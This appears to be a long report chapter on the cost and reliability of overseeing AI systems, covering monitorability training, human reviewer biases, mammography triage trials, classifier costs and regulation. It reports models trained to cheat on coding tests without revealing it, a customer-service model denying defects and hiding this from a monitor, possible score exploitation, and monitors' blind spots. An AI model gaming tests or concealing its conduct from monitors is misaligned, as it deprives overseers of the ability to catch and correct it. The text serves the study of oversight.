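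Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had made such a choice, because companies keep their models' designs secret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes independently verified reports on *opaque serial depth*, which is roughly how many steps of computation a model can do in a row without writing anything readable. The lower a model's depth, the more of its intermediate results it has to write down to solve a long problem. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, if the model is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

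The verifiers wouldn't have to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements could be enough. That would be much weaker than direct inspection, but companies are more likely to accept it. It would also give some warning before a hard-to-monitor design came into general use.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

A developer can also train a model to make its reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, whatever the output is. Their method needs no labels and no monitor. The more obvious method, rewarding the model whenever a monitor reaches the right verdict, requires labels for every kind of misbehaviour and may suit only that monitor.

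For each task, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The method then calculates how likely each output would be after each piece of reasoning, including reasoning from the other attempts. The reward for an attempt is:

(1 / output length) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each attempt's reasoning))]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 across all the attempts' reasoning. The difference in logarithms is log 3, or about 1.1, so the reasoning contains information specific to the output. If the reasoning is so vague that the output would be equally likely after any other attempt's reasoning, the difference is zero. The output's length then scales the reward so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer outputs.

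The method has two safeguards. It gives no extra reward for improving reasoning already in the most informative quarter, so training concentrates on the worst cases. It also penalises the model for changing what it does after a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by giving ordinary phrases new, private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had become uninformative. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks without revealing it. Another, playing a customer-service agent, had learned to deny product defects and hide this from a monitor.

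| | Coding model | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour before training | 86% | 56% |
| Misbehaviour after training | 27% | 25% |
| Monitor's catch rate before | 1.4% | 39.5% |
| Monitor's catch rate after | 37.4% | 93.1% |
| Undetected cases per 100 before | 85 | 34 |
| Undetected cases per 100 after | 17 | 2 |

The coding model improved mainly because it cheated less. Even if the monitor's catch rate had stayed at 1.4%, the fall in cheating would have cut the undetected cases from 85 to about 26. The share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, and the monitor's false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more of the cheating, but its false alarm rate reached 20% and only 21% of the programs were correct.

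Longer reasoning doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers instead rewarded the coding model for writing more, its reasoning grew to about the same length, but the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating.

The method may also lower the monitorability tax. The researchers first trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, which saves money but reduced its monitorability score on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

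It helped even when nothing had damaged the reasoning beforehand. On three sets of harmful requests, researchers asked a monitor to predict from part of a model's reasoning whether the model's answer would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. An activation probe also improved on all three sets, so a developer who uses both kinds of evidence could benefit from both improvements.

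A reward-seeking model might try to raise this score without becoming more open, for instance by copying its answer into its reasoning. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B exactly how the score worked. The model copied its answers more often, but a judge found a deliberate attempt to exploit the score in only about 1% of cases, and the average score barely differed from that of a model that wasn't told about it. A more capable model might find a more effective way to exploit the score.

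These results show that a loss of monitorability isn't always permanent, but they come from open models well behind the frontier, several of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheating. Nobody yet knows whether the gains survive further training to make a model more capable, or how much the method helps with a model that no longer needs to write down its reasoning.

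Using the method on agents would also take a lot of compute. It scores every output after every piece of reasoning, so 16 attempts at a task require 256 scores. An agent's work may involve hundreds of steps, and each step can lead to a different continuation, so the amount of compute rises quickly for the long tasks on which a weaker checker most needs help.

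## How well people perform as the expensive check

In most of the examples so far, we have assumed that experts correctly judge the outputs they review. This matters because experts settle the doubtful cases, reveal what the weaker model misses and provide the reliable labels. Developers also rely heavily on people in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation. But reviewers follow bad advice from machines, lose attention when problems are rare, and often lack the time or knowledge to judge an output.

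### Following the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can affect any reviewer who sees the cheap check's verdict next to the output they are reviewing.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce people's accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, which were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

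Other studies found much less of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where it was wrong.

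In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In oversight, that mistake is no safer, because a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag lets a bad output through.

*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Developers can therefore hope that committed specialists will do better, although the radiologists were also specialists.

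A model's advice may also help reviewers least when the model is wrong, which is when they most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a developer would escalate. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

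### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

An expensive check should involve more than a glance at the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more effort helps people check a model that knows more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

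In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People made a guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

People can be a useful check even when their overall accuracy doesn't show it. Each person was given one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got it right, often because they caught the model contradicting itself. In 20 of those 72 cases, however, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. The overall score implies that people also abandoned about 18% of the model's correct answers.

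If a developer used reviewers with these error rates to decide which outputs to accept, even free reviews would help only if accepting a bad output were between about 1.4 and 4 times as bad as rejecting a good one. Below that range, the developer would do better to accept everything, and above it, to reject everything.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

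The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, suggested questions and online research | 73% |
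| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |

The 106 people did roughly 1,700 hours of research and scored no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Afterward they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed one claim in an answer became surer of its conclusion, even if that claim had little to do with the mistake. Paying some of them $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

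Two of the ten people who worked without GPT-4 scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen its answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered scores, but the result suggests that choosing the right reviewer may matter more than giving an average reviewer more help. The participants were mostly laypeople checking specialist claims. An expert in contract law would presumably have done better on the contract law questions, at least until models know more than the experts.

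The paper also casts doubt on a more hopeful 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when their conversation went beyond one exchange. People may have answered the questions they could themselves and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

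Most of the proposed remedies are better tests of whether an oversight method beats simply accepting the model's answer, still works on harder problems, and works for reviewers who already believe the model. Earlier research suggests showing reviewers the model's answer later, or showing them how uncertain the model is. Hiding the answer may not be enough, because reviewers can often guess it. For example, a reviewer judging whether a model is truthful about its own good behaviour knows in advance that it will claim to behave well.

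### Losing attention when problems are rare

When bad cases are rare, people become less inclined to call anything bad, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real cases. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images.

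Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. If three reviewers each miss a bad case with probability m, and their errors are independent, a majority of them misses it with probability:

m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

A majority vote lowers a 30% miss rate to about 22% but raises a 60% miss rate to about 65%. In the experiment, majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student did.

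Automatic triage could reduce this problem by sending experts a set of cases in which bad ones are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread 758 old mammograms without telling them that half came from women with cancer.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women wrongly recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 2% |
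| Rereading, half with cancer | 81% | 33% |
| Rereading with AI advice | 75% | 14% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to suspect it. The comparison isn't perfect, because different radiologists, who could see each woman's earlier images, had done the original screening.

A cheap check also affects how common harmful changes are among those experts review. In the earlier example with 10,000 code changes, 0.5% of all changes are harmful, but about 17% of those flagged on the stricter setting are. Triage may therefore make the experts more alert as well as saving them time. The risk of missing harmful changes is greater in random audits of changes that the check passed, since only 0.2% of these are harmful. If auditors miss half of the harmful changes they see, a developer will conclude that the cheap check misses half as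 many as it does. Mixing the audit sample with the flagged changes, without telling reviewers which is which, should help.

### Too little time or expertise

Reviewers also miss problems because they don't know how to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic tests. The instructions had explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

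People found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only seven people were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no difference. If the experts in the code-change example did only as well as the average participant, they would find about 12 of the 30 harmful changes flagged on the stricter setting.

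When reviewers missed the defect, they usually didn't realize it. In 79% of these cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run routine checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Reviewers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this difference is probably time spent fixing the defect, so requiring longer reviews might help less than one would expect from these figures.

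The pathology experts gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, but their resulting errors were larger under pressure.

Some material is too long for any affordable number of people to read. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an extreme case. The roughly 1,300 transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026). At eight hours per novel, the three investigators would have had to read full-time for more than 13 years to finish the transcripts. They had six days on site, and the AI agents that read for them used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits.

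This made the human judgment depend on the machines it was meant to check. Hall and Thompson quote the investigators' warnings that the agents may have made errors nobody caught, that the agents' biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and that the analysis had no protection against deceptive agents. In one case, an AI analyst suggested that another had overstated a concern, partly because the agent under investigation had "approval from the board". The board was a message board used by the agents under investigation. A developer who budgets for an expert investigation should therefore ask how much of the evidence the experts will read themselves.

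### A large trial of machine triage

The strongest evidence that a machine can direct scarce experts well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or AI-supported screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

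In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. A person still read every mammogram, so the score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too.

About 90% of the mammograms went to just one radiologist each, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in workload was 44% in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

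| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters because screening alone can't show which cancers it missed. Some of them become apparent when a woman falls ill before her next screening. These cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The higher detection rate at screening was statistically significant.

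Because the radiologists in the AI group got both triage and marked images, the trial can't show how much each contributed. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, by contrast, AI advice made radiologists miss more cancers. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers in that experiment, compared with 64% for the original screeners and 84% for the radiologists rereading the mammograms without AI. Advice could have moved people's performance towards the AI's in both studies. If so, it would help in ordinary screening and do harm when reviewers are alert enough to outperform the AI.

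The trial resembles the oversight of AI agents in how rare the problems were. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, which is similar to the 5 in 1,000 code changes that were harmful in the earlier example. The arrangement can therefore work when problems are rare.

But tumours don't adapt to the rule that low-scoring images get only one reader, whereas training could teach an untrusted model to produce flaws that score as low-risk. Tumours also look much the same from year to year, while each new model makes different mistakes. And hospitals eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, so they can check the triage, while a hidden flaw in software may never be found. The trial is therefore better evidence about familiar, unintentional errors than about a model that adapts to its overseers.

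### What helps reviewers

As a simple precaution, reviewers can record their judgment before they see anyone else's. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes how, in European breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram without knowing the other's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. A developer could likewise hide the trusted model's verdict until the expert has given one. The pathology experts recorded their own estimates first and seldom gave in to the AI, but that doesn't prove the order made the difference. Independent second reviews double the expert time needed, so a developer might follow the Swedish trial and reserve them for the riskiest outputs.

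*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding an AI's uncertain predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led the clinicians to miss more real cases. A developer mainly worried about misses would need to use this method carefully.

The evidence for planting test cases is stronger. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues had 290 people judge images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images were tests with known answers, and people learned after each test whether they had been right. When half of the test images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the images but raised more false alarms.

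The tests also let the researchers correct people's judgments afterwards. Some participants gave a probability p that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers adjusted it to a new value f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the answers on the test images. If both were 1, a judgment of 30% would become about 54%, so a cancerous cell that had been missed would be detected. The researchers adjusted each person's judgments, averaged nine people's, then adjusted the average. This reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Combining nine people's yes-or-no answers instead missed about 28% of the cancerous cells.

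These were images with two possible labels, which are much simpler than an agent's work. Planted cases also take up expensive reviewing time. If a team spends a third of its reviews on them, its reviewers must catch problems at one and a half times their former rate to find as many real ones. But planted cases let a developer measure how often reviewers miss problems, which the reviewers' confidence doesn't reveal. They may have to be frequent, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the true decline could be much smaller.

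Reviewers seem to benefit more from evidence they can check themselves than from a machine's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and supporting evidence. Using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's was also more accurate than relying on either alone.

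Evidence is useful only if it bears on the likely mistake. In the confirmation-bias study, specialists judged that only about 40% of the research questions GPT-4 suggested would lead a layperson somewhere useful, which may be why the list didn't help. For code, a developer could ask the agent for tests of each requirement and have the expert judge whether those tests would expose a violation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed defects when a test visibly failed, but none of these studies measured whether reviewers can tell a thorough set of tests from one that only looks thorough.

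## What the checks cost and whether developers will pay

Second opinions, planted test cases and longer reviews make reviewers more reliable but take more of their time. This labour is the most visible cost of checking, but checking also delays work, blocks some good work by mistake, and uses computing power when a model reviews the outputs. A developer also gives up some ability by choosing an older model that people understand better, or one whose reasoning is easier to read (the "monitorability tax").

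The main burden of a check depends on the work being checked. An audit after the fact delays nobody, so its cost is nearly all labour. An automatic filter on a chatbot needs almost no labour, but it uses computing power and annoys users. When agents write code and experts review it, the experts usually cost far more than the computers.

### Pricing the code-change example

In the earlier example, a team had 10,000 code changes a week to check, 50 of them harmful. Its cheap check flagged 179 changes on the stricter setting and 538 on the looser one. Suppose a model's review costs $0.05 and a person's costs $40, for half an hour at $80 an hour. The stricter setting then costs $7,660 a week, with $500 for the model to review all 10,000 changes and $7,160 for people to review the 179 it flags.

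| Policy | Weekly cost | Harmful changes found | Harmful changes missed | Cost per harmful change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter setting, people review every flag | $7,660 | 30 | 20 | $255 |
| Looser setting, people review every flag | $22,020 | 40 | 10 | $551 |
| People review everything | $400,000 | 50 | 0 | $8,000 |

Finding the last few harmful changes costs far more per change than the averages in the last column. Moving from the stricter to the looser setting finds ten more harmful changes for another $14,360, or $1,436 each. Moving from there to human review of everything finds the final ten for about $37,800 each.

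The stricter setting is worth paying for if a missed change would do more than $255 of damage, the looser one if it would do more than $1,436, and review of everything only if it would do more than about $37,800. A bug that takes an engineer a day to fix, at a cost of $640, justifies only the stricter setting. A flaw that exposed every customer's records could easily justify reviewing everything, if the team could find 125 full-time reviewers to do the 5,000 hours of work a week.

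People account for 93% of the cost of the stricter setting, so making the model's reviews free would save little. More expensive reviews might save a good deal by raising fewer false alarms. Reviews that cost ten times as much would add $4,500 a week, and would pay for themselves if they caught the same harmful changes and avoided 113 of the 149 false alarms.

The table leaves out the cost of delay. If each flagged change waits four hours for a reviewer and every hour of waiting costs the team $10, delaying the 149 good changes flagged by the stricter setting adds about $6,000 a week. If humans reviewed every change, the same wait would add almost $400,000 a week.

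The table also assumes that reviewers never miss anything. If they caught only 39% of flaws, as the programmers did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the stricter setting would find about 12 harmful changes a week, and human review of every change would find about 20 for $400,000. Adding a second, independent review of each flagged change would let the stricter setting find about 19, at a total cost of $14,820. Even if the two reviewers missed some of the same flaws, this would be a much better use of money than having one person review every change.

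### What deployed classifiers cost

Researchers have measured the burden of one safeguard that works on a large scale. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

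Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs made the system less practical to deploy. They then tried several cheaper designs.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first generation | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
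| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then the larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Better engineering and a newer model produced much of the saving between the second and third designs. The saving between the third and fourth is easier to trace. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, running the small one costs about 0.33. The small classifier passes about 10% of exchanges to the larger one, which adds 0.10, so the third design costs about 0.43. The small classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that because it reads everything. The fourth design replaces it with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

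In the code-change example, the expensive check accounts for most of the spending instead, because a person's review costs 800 times as much as a model's, whereas the larger classifier costs only three times as much as the small one. A developer should work out which stage uses most of the money before trying to make either cheaper.

The newest design adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% in the table. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the small 2025 sample. The previous design cost eight times as much but refused slightly fewer requests than the newest one.

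These figures show that an automatic check on a narrow subject can be very cheap. If the check in the code-change example wrongly flagged only 0.05% of good changes, it would raise about 5 false alarms instead of 149, and the weekly bill would fall from $7,660 to about $1,900. But a question about nerve gas is much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program. Even Claude Code's two-step check, which also looks for fairly obvious dangers, wrongly flags 0.4% of actions, which is eight times the 0.05% rate.

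### How checking eats into the time AI saves

Developers and their customers use AI largely to save time, so time spent on checking reduces what they gain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

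Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task, which gives a break-even time for correcting an error. In an experiment with consultants, for example, those who used GPT-4 and had some training in prompting finished a deliberately difficult task 11.5 minutes faster, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using the model therefore saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245).

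Even a perfect model can't save the time people spend checking it. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. If an expert reviews every output, the work can go at most 3.6 times faster (404 / (109 + 4.5)). If the expert also has to redo the 61% of attempts that weren't rated better than an expert's own work, the gain shrinks to 1.12 times. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. GPT-5 is an old model, but a newer one that finished instantly and never made a mistake would raise the limit only to 3.7, unless reviews also got faster.

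How long should a reviewer spend on each draft? Lijo's model uses four quantities:

- q is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the cost of repairing an error the reviewer finds, in minutes.
- c is the cost of an error that escapes, in minutes.

The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). As the reviewer reads on without finding anything, an undiscovered error becomes less likely, so each further minute is worth less. The reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft contained an error and the search has missed it falls to:

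q† = κ / (c − R)

The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(q / q†), or zero if q is below q†. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that is missed, q† is 5/590, or 0.85%.

| | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Expected cost per draft, including escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts have an error | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
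| Error rate halved to 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 14.4 minutes |
| Time to find an error halved instead | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% | 11.4 minutes |
| Error rate cut to 1% instead | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |

Unless the model's error rate is below 0.85%, a more accurate model saves time but doesn't improve the finished work, because the reviewer checks less. Below that rate, the reviewer stops checking altogether, and the work does improve. Making errors easier to find, for example by putting the source next to each figure, saves time and also halves the number of errors that remain in the finished work. In this example, it helps more than halving the model's error rate but less than cutting that rate by 90%.

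Lijo presents the advantage of easier verification as an untested prediction. The escape rate is constant under the assumed search formula but drifts under other assumptions. The model also assumes no false alarms and at most one important error per draft. For oversight, a more useful result may be that checking time grows slowly with the stakes. If an escaped error led to a loss of 100,000 minutes instead of 600, the best checking time for an AI model that is wrong 10% of the time would rise from 12 minutes to 38. This holds only if more searching eventually finds the error, which it won't if the reviewer can't recognise the flaw.

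In this model, trusting an AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall. A reviewer who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts. Its instructions said to count each lookup of a figure as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When 30% of the briefs contained a planted error and the reviewer knew this, it missed none. When Lijo falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with an error. By the instructions' own values, the skipped lookups saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed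 errors lost an average of 135. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. The experiment covered one model and one simple task, but a developer could easily repeat it with its own checker.

Checking can also waste money. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model drafted the briefs and Sonnet checked every line but found no mistakes. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The cheaper model had made no unplanned errors in 140 briefs, which was enough to justify skipping the review at those prices, though Lijo knew this only because somebody had checked all 140.

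### Human time as the bottleneck

Software companies already face this limit. As AI speeds up the writing of code, review becomes the next bottleneck, according to Hale (2026), *AI agents are great at writing new code*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

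If people spent as long as before on each of those 88% and no time on the rest, the same staff could handle only about 14% more changes (1/0.88). They could handle many more if AI also cut the time they spent on each one, but the 88% figure doesn't measure that time. "Steer or contribute" also covers much more than checking. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI can evidently speed up research while people remain involved in most of it.

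The code-change example seems optimistic, because people look at only 1.8% of the changes on the stricter setting, while at DeepMind they are involved in 88%. Extra checks may cost a developer in that position less than $40 each, since somebody already knows what most of the changes are for. But the person who steered a change is a less independent judge of it, and each check still takes time that could go to the next change.

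### Why rivalry favours too little checking

A developer pays for all of its checks but would bear only part of the harm they prevent. Suppose a missed harmful change does $10,000 of damage, $1,000 to the developer and $9,000 to its customers and other people. With the looser setting, finding each additional harmful change costs $1,436, which is worth spending to prevent $10,000 of total damage but not to prevent only the developer's $1,000 loss. If the developer keeps the stricter setting, it saves $4,360 a week after its own losses, while everyone else is $90,000 a week worse off.

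Competition makes this worse. A developer may be willing to pay for slower, more careful work if its rivals do the same, but not if acting alone would lose it customers to a company that releases its models sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf criticizes Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but agrees on this point.

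The argument is strongest for harms that fall on outsiders. If an agent deletes its own developer's database, the developer bears most of the loss and has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. If the agent attacks a stranger's computer, the developer may lose little beyond its reputation. In a very large disaster, the developer can lose no more than the company is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst harms.

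### Whether reliability sells and costs fall

One reply is that customers will pay for AI they can rely on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice pushes others to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

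Amodei has a commercial interest in this account, but the Race to the Top is a plausible mechanism for qualities that buyers and recruits can see. It is much weaker for a low miss rate, which even the developer may not know. Users notice delays and false alarms every day. Engineers abandon code reviewers that raise too many false alarms, and many Claude Code users turn off permission requests. Customers like these reward a developer for checking less. Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

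The falling cost of checks is a better reason for optimism. Anthropic's classifiers once added 23.7% to the computing bill but later added only about 1%, which leaves a company little reason to drop them. Cheaper checks can also bring a developer's interests closer to everyone else's. If tools that lay out the evidence halved the cost of a human review to $20, each extra find from the looser setting would cost $718 instead of $1,436. The developer who bears $1,000 of the damage would then choose the looser setting without outside pressure.

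So far, though, the measured savings are in computing. Human review gets cheaper only if each review takes less time or fewer outputs need review, and agents keep producing more outputs. Lower prices also don't reduce delays, which may matter more to a company racing its competitors than its computing bill.

### Rules that bind every rival

If a law makes every developer pay for the same checks, none of them falls behind by paying. Amodei uses this argument for legislation, writing that a single company's "defection" could endanger the public even if its rivals operated safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what the November essay proposes:

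- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block unacceptably risky ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
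- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The waiting period is the measure that most directly imposes delay, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons grow by 46% to 77% in that time. A company that waited would probably lose less than that, because its older models could keep working on the next one, but the growth is large enough that few would choose to wait that long alone. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days, in which time horizons grow by about 9%. It has also delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company can evidently tolerate some delay by itself, but Anthropic has volunteered for much less than it wants the law to require.

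A longer wait would leave more time for expensive checks, since slow investigations and tests of whether a new model could serve as a trusted checker are easier to fit into 90 days than into 14. But the proposals deal mainly with how companies train, test and release models. They wouldn't specify how many of its agents' 10,000 weekly code changes a developer should review, so a developer could pass every test before release and still check too little afterwards. Evaluators inside the company might notice this, but they would need enough access to measure the miss rate.

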